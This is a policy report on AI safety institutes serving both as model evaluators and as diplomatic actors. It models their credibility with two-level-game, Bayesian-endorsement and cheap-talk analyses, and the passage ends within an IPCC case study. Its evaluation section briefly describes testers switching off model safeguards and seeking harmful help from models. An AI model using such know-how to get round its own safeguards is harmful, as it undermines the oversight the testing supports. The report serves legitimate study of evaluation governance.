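# When National AI Safety Institutes Serve Diplomacy More Than Technical Evaluation

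## AI safety institutes and their two jobs

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By July 2026 an international network of such bodies had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Official names differ and keep changing. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls the American body CAISI throughout.

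Many of these institutes have a second job representing their government abroad. Their staff host foreign counterparts, negotiate agreements on testing and argue for their country's approach to AI. The worry about this dual role is that a tester should report whatever the test found, while a diplomat chooses what to say, and when, for its effect on the listener. There is also a reasonable case for combining the two jobs, because companies may share unreleased models more readily with a government body than with a university laboratory, and foreign ministries may read what that body writes. Governments put climate scientists, seismologists and weapons inspectors in much the same position long before they began testing AI models, and those cases are old enough for outsiders to check who was right.

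### From Bletchley to Seoul

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model to a British taskforce of April 2023. The government turned it into an institute that November, around the time of the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, and 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations. The institute's diplomatic purpose was public from its launch. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Rishi Sunak called the institute a "global hub" and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called it an "international standard bearer".

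Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, over twenty countries affirmed that such institutes had a role in international cooperation on AI risk (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The Seoul Statement also announced the network. It did not define the network's specific goals or mechanisms, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Technical experts from the network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

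Most of the institutes can advise companies but not compel them. Araujo and colleagues found that the three earliest, in Britain, America and Japan, all lacked regulatory powers. Without such powers, UK AISI cannot force a company to disclose anything, demand changes to a model or block a release, as Rost (2026) explains in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act, as Variengien and Martinet (2024) note in *AI Safety Institutes*. Elsewhere, institutes see unreleased models because companies let them, so they depend on the goodwill of the firms they test as well as the ministers who fund them.

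### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The tester first needs access to the model. A public chatbot provides only weak access, because the developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides what the model knows. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the institute wants instead: a version that helps with every request, the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. For a closed model, only the developer can grant this. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone, including a rival state, can run and test it without asking.

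The tester then has to decide what to measure. In *Best Practice* (2026), the member institutes of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ask evaluators to define an ability before testing it and to check that the chosen tasks measure it. They also warn about contamination, in which a model scores higher because its training data included the test questions.

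UK AISI tests models in several ways. Question sets measure what a model knows about subjects such as chemistry. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In one common format, testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether the model can find it. Domain experts also try to get harmful help from the model in open conversation. Human uplift studies, the most laborious method, compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. UK AISI described a plan to work in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, with a finished report in one to two weeks, and slower manual work, running to several weeks, would follow where the quick results looked worrying.

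A model's test score depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. "Elicitation" means getting a model's best performance out of it, by rewording prompts, adding software tools or training it further. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and too much on the scored tasks makes it look stronger, so UK AISI keeps practice tasks separate from test tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants identical scoring rules for every model but lets prompts differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. That is sensible, but it allows testers to put more effort into some models than others. If an evaluator spends a month working on one country's model and an afternoon on another's, they will find a gap between the two, and readers won't be able to tell from the scores alone what caused it.

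Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions and hidden flags. For longer answers, UK AISI uses a second language model to grade against criteria written by experts, and calibrates it with scores from human experts. A raw score means little on its own, so the institute compares each result with those of people or other leading models. Even then, small gaps can be noise. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian ministry that houses that country's institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range one would expect if the test were repeated with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scored 87 might be no better.

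The last step is the report, which ISED wants to give the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. UK AISI drafts and approves much of its report before it loads the model, including the headline claims it expects to make, which limits how much a surprising result can change the method afterwards. No institute should conclude from this process that a model is safe. UK AISI judged the science too immature to certify safety, and Rost adds that a test can show that a capability is present but cannot prove it absent. Somebody therefore has to decide how to word an uncertain result, and in an institute with a dual role that person may have a foreign audience in mind.

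### Two lists of duties

On the testing side, the institutes' own documents yield roughly these duties:

- testing models before and after release for help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, for the ability to act without supervision, and for weak safeguards;
- building methods that others can use, such as Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, and the network's guidance;
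- warning developers about flaws they can still fix, and warning ministers about risks on the way;
- research on how to make models safer and on what a given test can support.

The diplomatic duties are as concrete:

- representing the state, which for CAISI includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* puts it (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency);
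- hosting, as CAISI did for network members in San Diego in December 2025, or as Britain did when it gave its institute the secretariat of an international scientific report on AI;
- signalling, for example by offering test results as "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development", a phrase from the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*;
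- bargaining with counterparts over joint tests, shared information and international standards.

Some work belongs on both lists, because the same material can easily serve as both a measurement and an argument. At Bletchley, the British team showed delegates demonstrations of AI risk. Three months later, UK AISI explained in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that the purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience the state of the field. Some of the material was real measurement. On a set of 101 microbiology questions, for instance, language models had gone from about 5% correct to 60% in two years. Other parts had weaker evidence. The finding that models might help novice hackers came from expert judgement, with no trial of novices working unaided. To its credit, UK AISI disclosed these limits itself.

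### Which job comes first

An institute's mandate is a poor guide to whether it does more diplomacy than evaluation. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a survey by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that some institutes' stated goals may differ from their visible actions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) promises that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" and, in the same sentence, for approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". This could be a contradiction or a plain description of two tasks, and only CAISI's conduct can settle which. The balance between diplomacy and evaluation is a matter of degree, and it may change from one year, or one report, to the next.

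An institute's budget is one sign of whether it puts technical evaluation or diplomacy first. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, far more than attending summits requires. Araujo and colleagues list the American institute's 2024/25 budget as $10 million. A large technical budget makes it unlikely that testing is only for show. A small budget is weaker evidence that an institute favors diplomacy, since it may simply lack funds. The split between testers and liaison staff would be more informative, but these totals do not include it.

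Reporting lines and staffing are more informative. In 2024 the three earliest institutes answered to ministries for science, commerce or industry, and none to a foreign ministry. CAISI reports to NIST's director, and five of the six teams described in NIST's *Careers at CAISI* exist to measure or secure AI systems; the sixth writes guidelines and manages partnerships. On that evidence, CAISI looks more like a laboratory than its list of duties suggests. But an organisation chart does not show who has informal access to the director. UK AISI advertises its backing from "No. 10", the prime minister's office, and Rost notes that ministers created it without legislation and that its mandate shifted twice in its first fifteen months. An institute in that position has good reason to stay useful to ministers, whatever they want.

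An institute's choice of models to test can reveal a lot about its priorities. In 2024 UK AISI said that it picked models by their estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them and how widely available they were. An institute that put diplomacy first would pick by nationality or by the date of the next summit. But both approaches can lead to the same choice, because a rival country's newest model may also be dangerous. Better evidence is whether the institute ran the same tests on its own country's models, with the same effort to elicit their capabilities, and published those scores too.

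Control over publication may be the best sign of whether an institute serves diplomacy more than technical evaluation, though outsiders rarely see who exercises it. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only a selection of its results. There are legitimate reasons for such secrecy. ISED would withhold weapons-related questions, techniques for breaking safeguards, and test sets that could leak into the next model's training data. A pattern of publishing results that flatter the home country and withholding those that are embarrassing but not dangerous would suggest diplomacy, as would a minister's office having the power to delay a report or rewrite its summary.

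### Three outcomes, and the evidence for each

Suppose an institute does put diplomacy first. That would matter only if it changed something, and there are three places to look.

An evaluation is good if its method suited the question and its answer was right. The best evidence about quality comes from errors that somebody later corrected, through a failed replication, a revised figure or new data. The direction of these errors matters more than their existence. Hard measurements go wrong in all directions, so a run of mistakes that all favour the government's bargaining position is hard to attribute to chance. A record with no known errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may only mean that nobody was able to check. Evaluations of open-weight models are easier to check, since a sceptic abroad can download the same model and rerun the test.

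Credibility is whether an audience believes a finding is technically sound, while legitimacy is whether it thinks the process was fair. A government may accept a number while resenting how others arrived at it. Allies risk little by praising a finding, so the evidence to look for is acceptance by the other side, as when its experts use the figure in their own work or its negotiators give up a position because of it. Rejection is harder to interpret, because a government can dismiss a sound finding that hurts its interests. Audiences can therefore disbelieve sound findings or believe unsound ones. UK AISI argues that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest. That is a strong argument when the alternative is a company's account of its own product. A foreign ministry will see it differently, since the institute belongs to the government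 it is negotiating with. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer, but a rival government would care at least as much about the evaluators' ties to their own government.

Information sharing between rivals means that one side gave the other test results, methods, reports of failures or other data that the recipient did not have and could use. Memoranda, joint statements and attendance lists do not count by themselves, because a government can keep attending meetings after it stops exchanging results. Rost writes that the United States withdrew from joint testing, while NIST's statement of February 2026 describes CAISI hosting members and helping to draft common practices, and these could both be true. Variengien and Martinet list commercial secrecy, national security and mismatched legal powers as obstacles, and these slow sharing even between friendly governments. ISED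 would send sensitive findings about broken safeguards to developers and to trusted public bodies such as the network's members, a group that does not include China. Some exchanges between rivals may also happen privately, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that they shared nothing.

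## The two-level game with a testing body in it

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Each government bargains with foreigners at one table and with its own legislators, ministries and interest groups at another, and a move that helps at one table can hurt at the other. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept almost all of these promises. Putnam argued that the deal worked because each government contained a faction that already wanted what the foreigners were demanding but could not win the argument alone. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately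 favoured.

In this model, an AI safety institute's findings can change what people at the domestic table will accept. If the institute has a dual role, its staff also sit at the foreign table.

### Ratifiers and win-sets

Putnam divides a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side separately discusses whether to ratify it. The division makes the logic easier to follow, though real negotiations are messier. Negotiators consult at home before they start and drop ideas they expect to fail there.

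Ratification here means any domestic decision that an agreement needs before it can work, whether or not anyone votes. If a government agrees on an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. For an exchange of AI test data, the ratifiers could include a legislature that funds the institute, a security agency that can classify its results, and the company that owns the model, which can block the exchange as effectively as a senate can block a treaty.

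*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) notes that formal ratification is rare and treats voters as the ratifiers instead, because leaders need their votes to stay in office. It seems doubtful that voters play this role for technical agreements. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Some 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. The details of a data exchange would probably interest voters even less, at least until something went wrong.

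A country's win-set is the set of agreements that its ratifiers would accept in a yes-or-no vote. Ratifiers compare the proposed deal with no deal, and they cannot amend it without reopening the talks. An agreement has to lie inside both countries' win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Their size depends on who the ratifiers are and what they want, the ratification rules (a two-thirds majority is harder to get than a simple one), what the negotiators do to win people over, and how bad no deal would be. Ratifiers who would lose little if the talks failed can be choosier, which is why Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains.

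Sometimes a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and the ratifiers then reject it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from ordinary cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Foreigners often can't tell the two kinds of defection apart, and a government that has changed its mind has reason to blame its legislature.

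A small win-set also has an advantage. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960, a negotiator who visibly cannot concede more is hard to push. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State kept reminding the Panamanians that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. But a win-set can become so small that no deal fits inside it. Milner and Rosendorff later found, in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (1997), that Schelling's advantage holds only under certain conditions. In their 1996 model, *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, internal divisions weaken a state's bargaining position abroad, and a united home front gives the executive its best chance of getting the agreement it wants.

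### Bargaining over test data

Let x be how much test data two rival states exchange about their AI models, from 0 (none) to 100 (everything they have). State A's ratifiers worry about leaks and will accept any x up to 45. State B's ratifiers think a token exchange is not worth the trouble and require at least 30. Any deal that both sides would ratify therefore lies between 30 and 45.

Now suppose A's institute reports that the shared results would help B get around the safeguards on A's models. A's ratifiers cut their limit to 25, so no deal is possible even if both sets of negotiators still want one. If the institute had instead reported that the two sides could exchange the data safely, the limit might have risen to 60, and any x from 30 to 60 would have been possible.

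If A's government wants a deal, it has a reason to hope for reassurance, but its negotiators also want to give away as little as possible. If the two sides split the difference between A's limit and B's minimum, the outcomes are as follows.

| What A's institute reports | A's limit | Possible deals | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 60 | 30 to 60 | 45 |
| Nothing new | 45 | 30 to 45 | 37.5 |
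| Mildly alarming | 35 | 30 to 35 | 32.5 |
| Very alarming | 25 | none | 0 |

A's negotiators do best with a report that is just alarming enough to tie their hands. That is difficult to arrange because they rarely know B's minimum. If they know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 40, a limit of 35 leaves a one-in-four chance that no deal is possible, and a limit of 25 leaves a three-in-four chance.

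The report's timing also matters. Suppose A's negotiators agree to x = 40, the alarming report comes out a week later, and A's ratifiers reject the deal. B might put this down to bad luck if the institute is independent. But if the institute has a dual role, B has to wonder whether A's government regretted its offer and arranged the report as a way out. B can't rule this out, even if the institute did nothing wrong and the report is correct.

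An institute's findings can also influence ratifiers abroad, an effect Putnam called reverberation. When people are unsure, a message from another country can change their minds or encourage a minority that already agreed. If A's institute persuaded B's ratifiers that even a small exchange was useful, B's minimum might fall from 30 to 20, making a deal possible even with A's limit at 25. Putnam expected reverberation to be more likely between countries with close relations, and more common in economic talks than in military ones, which is discouraging for rivals discussing dangerous AI models.

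A deal in this example is not good in itself. If exchanging data would help B defeat A's safeguards, the institute that stops the exchange is doing its job.

### Why ratifiers listen

So far we have assumed that the ratifiers believe whatever the institute reports. Helen Milner's *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997) asks why they should. Most legislators cannot judge a technical agreement themselves, so they watch how better-informed groups, called endorsers, respond to it. In the model that Milner and Rosendorff published in 1996, the endorsers are lobbies that inform Congress about a trade treaty. Their information makes cooperation more likely, especially where there would otherwise be none.

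How much an endorsement is worth depends on how often the endorser would have approved a bad deal. Suppose a ratifier starts out 50% confident that a deal is safe. An independent institute approves 90% of safe deals and 20% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the ratifier's confidence after an approval is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%.

A captured institute, one that bends its findings to suit its government, approves 95% of safe deals and 80% of unsafe ones. Its approval raises the ratifier's confidence that a deal is safe from 50% to only about 54% (0.475 / 0.875). The ratifier learns almost nothing, because the institute would probably have approved an unsafe deal too.

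Whether capture helps the government depends on how confident the ratifiers need to be that a deal is safe. If they need to be 70% confident, the captured institute's approval is useless, while an independent one would have got 55% of deals through. If they need to be only 52% confident, capture helps a lot, since 87.5% of deals pass, including four-fifths of the unsafe ones. Capture helps most when nobody knows about it, because ratifiers who mistake a captured institute for an independent one will be 82% confident when they should be 54% confident.

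An honest institute also suffers if ratifiers suspect it has been captured. A ratifier who thinks the institute is equally likely to be independent or captured will expect it to approve 92.5% of safe deals and 50% of unsafe ones. Approval then raises the ratifier's confidence that a deal is safe to 65%. Even though the institute did careful work, its approval lost more than half of its persuasive effect because it could not prove its independence.

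Bias does not always weaken an endorsement, though. Kreps and colleagues modelled a president who knows whether an adversary will honour an arms treaty and a legislature that does not. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the adversary cheats, so the legislature has little reason to trust the president's assurances. A hawkish defence specialist in the Senate can reassure it by endorsing the treaty. The president may even win the endorsement with a concession, such as more military spending elsewhere. Barack Obama won ratification of New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. If the endorser is hawkish enough, the endorsement remains credible even though everybody knows about the concession.

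By the same arithmetic, a hawkish institute that approved only half of all safe deals and 5% of unsafe ones would often block good agreements, but its approval would raise confidence that a deal was safe to 91%. The last row of the table adds an independent outsider, such as a university laboratory, that has poor access to the models and makes more mistakes.

| Endorser | Approves if safe | Approves if unsafe | Confidence after approval | Confidence after refusal |
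|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent institute | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Captured institute | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Hawkish institute | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Outsider with poor access | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |

The best argument for a dual role is that closeness to government may get an institute into the laboratories, and its approval could then be more informative than the outsider's, even with some bias. An institute that approved 90% of safe deals and 30% of unsafe ones would raise confidence to 75%, well above what the outsider could achieve. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real institute. But they show that independence and accuracy are different things, and that ratifiers need to weigh one against the other.

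### When the adviser wants a particular answer

Approval and refusal are crude signals. An institute could report a model's danger on a finer scale, but *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased adviser cannot make full use of one. The theory covers cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof of the main theorem, which still holds.

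Suppose a model's danger is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A's institute knows t, but B's government has to choose how strictly to restrict the model without knowing it. B wants the strictness to equal t, while the institute wants it to equal t + b, where b is the institute's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen strictness and the level it wants. If b is 0.1 and the true danger is 0.4, the institute wants B to act as if the danger were 0.5.

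If B took every number at face value, the institute would report 0.5. B knows this and would subtract 0.1, so the institute would add more, and B could not rely on precise reports. Reports that use a few broad categories, such as "low danger" and "high danger", can still be credible. An institute willing to exaggerate by 0.1 may not want to jump a whole category, because B would then react more strongly than even the institute wants.

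The boundaries between categories have to fall where the institute is indifferent between the two messages. B responds to each message by acting on the midpoint of that category. At a boundary t₁, with neighbouring boundaries t₀ below and t₂ above, the institute's preferred action t₁ + b must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This gives

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b.

Each category is wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. The lowest category needs a positive width, so

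2N(N−1)b < 1.

The largest whole number N that satisfies this is the maximum number of messages B can usefully distinguish. In *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the same limit for an adviser biased in the other direction.

| Bias b | Most messages B can distinguish | Boundaries | B's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.29 |

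The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between B's best guess and the truth. With a bias of 0.05, the institute can tell B whether a model's danger is low, medium or high. With a bias of 0.1, it can tell B only whether the danger is low or high. With a bias of 0.25, B learns nothing.

The categories also differ in width. With b = 0.05, "low" covers only 0 to 0.13, while "high" covers everything above 0.47. An institute known to exaggerate is most informative when it reports little danger, for much the same reason that a hawk's endorsement of a treaty is informative.

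A government that pressures its institute loses along with B. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that, with these preferences, both sides do better when messages are more informative. Foreigners end up ignoring the pressured institute, and its government would be better off if it could commit not to interfere. Even that would not guarantee informative messages, because every game of this kind also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages carry no information and nobody listens.

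This describes a real test report imperfectly, because some of a report can be checked by rerunning the test. When an adviser can prove what it found, a listener may reasonably treat silence as bad news. A second adviser also helps. Wolitzky shows that when two advisers both know the truth, the listener can sometimes learn all of it by responding to any disagreement in a way that both would hate. A joint testing exercise between institutes from rival states might work a little like this, although nobody would design it to punish disagreement so harshly.

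Comparisons can also be believable when absolute claims aren't. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller with two products wants the customer to buy either one. The customer learns nothing from hearing that both are excellent, but can believe that the first is better than the second, because the seller doesn't care which one the customer picks. That comparison raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. An institute might likewise be believed when it ranks two risks from the same model, even if nobody trusts its view of how large they are. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, since even a slight preference for one answer could spoil it.

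Finally, an institute with a dual role has more than one audience. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, found that an adviser can sometimes inform two listeners publicly when private messages would inform neither. Exaggerating to one audience may hurt the adviser with the other, which keeps the adviser closer to the truth. They also found that combining public and private messages sometimes conveys the most. For an institute, this suggests publishing its main finding first and then briefing foreign counterparts privately on the details.

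### What to expect from a dual role

The obvious prediction is that evaluation errors will favour the government's bargaining position, but that position changes. A government gains from mild alarm when it is looking for leverage and from reassurance when it has just signed a deal. With enough ingenuity, one could therefore explain almost any error after the fact. To test the prediction fairly, researchers have to establish what the government needed at the time, from instructions to negotiators or similar evidence, before looking at which way the error went.

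We should not expect many outright falsehoods either. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) extends the cheap-talk model to advisers who must spend resources to learn anything. In that setting, the adviser passes on everything she learns, but her bias affects what she chooses to find out. Similarly, an institute could publish only accurate numbers but choose its tests in a biased way. Checking the published scores would not reveal this bias, so the tests the institute did not run deserve as much attention as the results.

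An institute's credibility should depend more on suspected bias than on actual bias. Rivals should discount findings that suit the institute's government and accept findings that embarrass it. They should also discount less when they can check the work themselves, as they can with an open-weight model. If a rival dismissed findings that were both checkable and embarrassing to that government, that would count against the theory. The long American argument over the size of Soviet nuclear tests is a useful case because better data eventually became available.

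The cheap-talk model predicts that unverifiable messages between rivals will become vaguer as their interests diverge. Rivals would still issue joint statements about serious risks but would not share detailed assessments. Raw data and test methods should be easier to share credibly than verdicts, because the recipient can check them. In Putnam's model, sharing also requires somebody with the power to deliver what they promise. He remarks that a country might gain a bargaining advantage by sending a clerk with no authority to concede anything, and that foreigners sensibly refuse to deal with one. An independent scientist may be open but have no power to release classified results. An institute with a dual role may have that power, or at least know whom to ask. The dual role could therefore make sharing more common while making each shared verdict less believable.

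### Experts who change what states want

In all of these models, each government already knows what it wants, and experts only supply facts. The political scientist Peter Haas argued instead, in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), that governments facing complex technical problems are often unsure where their interests lie, and that networks of experts help them decide. He called such a network an epistemic community. Its members share beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, certain values, and a sense of what policy should achieve. They may work in different countries, even hostile ones.

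In the data-exchange example, this would mean that B's minimum of 30 was never fixed. B's ratifiers might have chosen it because they saw test data as a prize to extract from A. Experts on both sides might persuade them that early warning of accidents was the useful thing to exchange, and the two states would then negotiate over that instead of x. Scientists from rival states tried something similar when they designed ways to monitor a nuclear test ban.

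Haas thought epistemic communities gained lasting influence when their members took up posts in national administrations and international secretariats. On this view, expertise gets into policy through people who are both experts and officials, which is awkward for anyone who thinks experts should keep away from government. A fair objection is that governments choose which experts to hire, and may hire those who already agree with them. When policy then follows the experts' advice, it is hard to say who persuaded whom. The best evidence of the experts' influence would be a government that changed its position, against its earlier stated interests, after its experts had changed their minds.

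It is also unclear whether AI testing has an epistemic community yet. In Haas's account, experts need shared standards for judging evidence, and UK AISI itself considers the science of evaluation immature. Institutes can't do much to align their governments if they disagree about what a test proves.

David Cash and colleagues raised a different problem in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003). They argued from case studies of science in environmental and development policy that information influences decisions when the people concerned find it credible, salient (relevant to the decision at hand) and legitimate. Efforts to increase one of these qualities often reduce another. For example, involving officials in a study may make it more relevant to them but more suspect to everyone else, while excluding them may mean that an excellent report arrives after the decision.

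The Bayesian example leaves out salience because it assumes that the ratifiers read the report. A captured institute that the minister listens to moves confidence from 50% to 54%, while an independent one that everyone ignores leaves it at 50%. A dual role plausibly increases an institute's salience at home but reduces its legitimacy abroad. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile will depend on whose decision matters most. Cash and colleagues worked from case studies, so they can show that the trade-off occurs but not how large it is. They also thought that institutions could reduce it by translating between experts and decision-makers and by mediating their disputes.

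### Can anyone be independent?

The independent institute in the example has zero bias, but Sheila Jasanoff's work gives reason to doubt that such an institute exists. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the scientific advisers of American regulatory agencies and found that they could not cleanly separate science from policy. Advisers and officials negotiated where to draw the line, and advice often worked best when they had some room to do so.

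The word "safe" illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. One honest institute might call that safe and another might not, and more testing wouldn't settle the disagreement because it is about how much risk is acceptable. If A's institute applies A's standard, B may consider the judgment biased even though it seems like common sense to A.

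This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't make capture meaningless. We can still check whether an institute applies its own standard consistently. If it calls a doubling of risk alarming in a rival's model and acceptable in a domestic one, it is biased by any definition. Some parts of the work are also much easier to separate from politics than others. For example, two testers who disagree about acceptable risk can still agree that a model answered 83 questions out of 100.

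David Guston took the argument in a more practical direction in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001). A boundary organisation works between science and politics, involves people from both, and answers to both. Guston argues that this double accountability can keep it stable, because neither side can pull it too far without losing the other. Governments' line-by-line approval of scientists' climate summaries is perhaps the most elaborate attempt at such accountability.

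Guston's idea suggests asking who on the scientific side could hold a dual-role institute accountable for a bad report. Ministers can cut its budget or replace its director. Outside scientists provide some balance if they can see its methods, rerun its tests and embarrass it in public. If the methods are secret and staff cannot speak freely, the institute answers only to politicians. But even a well-balanced institute answers to its own country's scientists and politicians, and a rival government may not trust either group.

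### What the model leaves out

Putting all test data on one scale from 0 to 100 hides important differences. One working method for breaking a safeguard may matter more than a hundred harmless scores. Putnam also allowed for negotiations over several issues and showed that negotiators can trade across them. A's ratifiers might accept more data exchange in return for something unrelated, such as access to a market. An institute concerned only with testing would have no say in such a trade and might not hear of it.

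The examples are also one-off encounters, whereas real institutes report repeatedly and take years to build a reputation for accuracy. This should restrain an institute that expects to need its reputation later, though it restrains a minister less if the next election comes before another failed replication.

Governments also misread each other. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about domestic politics abroad, even though their countries were allies with a free press. A rival's domestic limits are even harder to estimate, so negotiators may miss a deal that ratifiers on both sides would have accepted.

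The model fits one-party states least well. Putnam did not think ratification had to be democratic, and he cited the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A party leadership or a security ministry can block an agreement as effectively as a senate can. But he also argued that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim convincingly that pressure at home rules out a concession. The claim is hard to believe when the people who sent the negotiator could approve the deal tomorrow. An endorser's job also changes when the only ratifiers are a few senior officials. It can brief them privately and has little reason to persuade anyone in public, so outsiders may never learn what it advised or whether anyone listened.

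In negotiations between the United States and China over exchanging AI test data, a Chinese negotiator may cite domestic constraints. The Americans would have trouble telling whether this was a bluff or whether a security ministry had just firmly refused.

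## Climate science: governments approving the IPCC's summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. It does no experiments and runs no climate models of its own. Scientists write its long reports, but its 195 member governments, several of which depend on oil exports, negotiate the wording of a short summary. No single foreign ministry controls the panel, so it doesn't have a dual role in quite the way an AI safety institute can. But it has mixed assessment with diplomacy since 1988, long enough for outsiders to compare its drafts with its final texts and its projections with what happened.

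### Who writes and who approves

A full assessment has three volumes, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (cutting emissions), plus a synthesis. The work can involve 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but an elected bureau for each volume selects them and can choose people who weren't nominated. Drafts go first to expert reviewers, then to experts and governments together.

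At the end of this process, governments approve the summaries and accept the chapters. In its procedures, the IPCC (2018) defines "approval" as detailed, line-by-line discussion and agreement, and reserves it for summaries. To "accept" the chapters, governments need only consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing them line by line. Based on the comparison in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, each volume of the fifth assessment (2013–14) had about 2,000 pages, and its Summary for Policymakers had perhaps thirty.

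*What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* fairly describes the IPCC's process as scientifically independent except at its final stage, but that stage produces the summary, which is the part people read. Hughes (2024) explains in *The Politics of Approval* that the summary's short sentences are what end up in the media, ministers' speeches and UN negotiations.

### A carbon budget in Stockholm

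In September 2013 delegates met in Stockholm to approve the summary of the physical-science volume. The volume reported that warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed "carbon budget" for any temperature limit. This raises the question of who gets to emit what remains of the budget. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea got into the report, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that objected.

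Well before the meeting, once the chapters were complete, governments received a draft summary and sent written comments, and the authors revised the draft. Chapter 12's authors had already heard through review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the budget, so they took care to back up each sentence of the chapter.

At the session, delegates go through the summary one sentence at a time. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes the process. Delegates object or suggest amendments, and the report's authors explain the evidence and propose new wording on the spot. A sentence passes when every government agrees to it and it is consistent with the underlying chapters. In Stockholm, some delegates complained that a figure linking carbon dioxide to temperature ignored other greenhouse gases.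 The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to pass.

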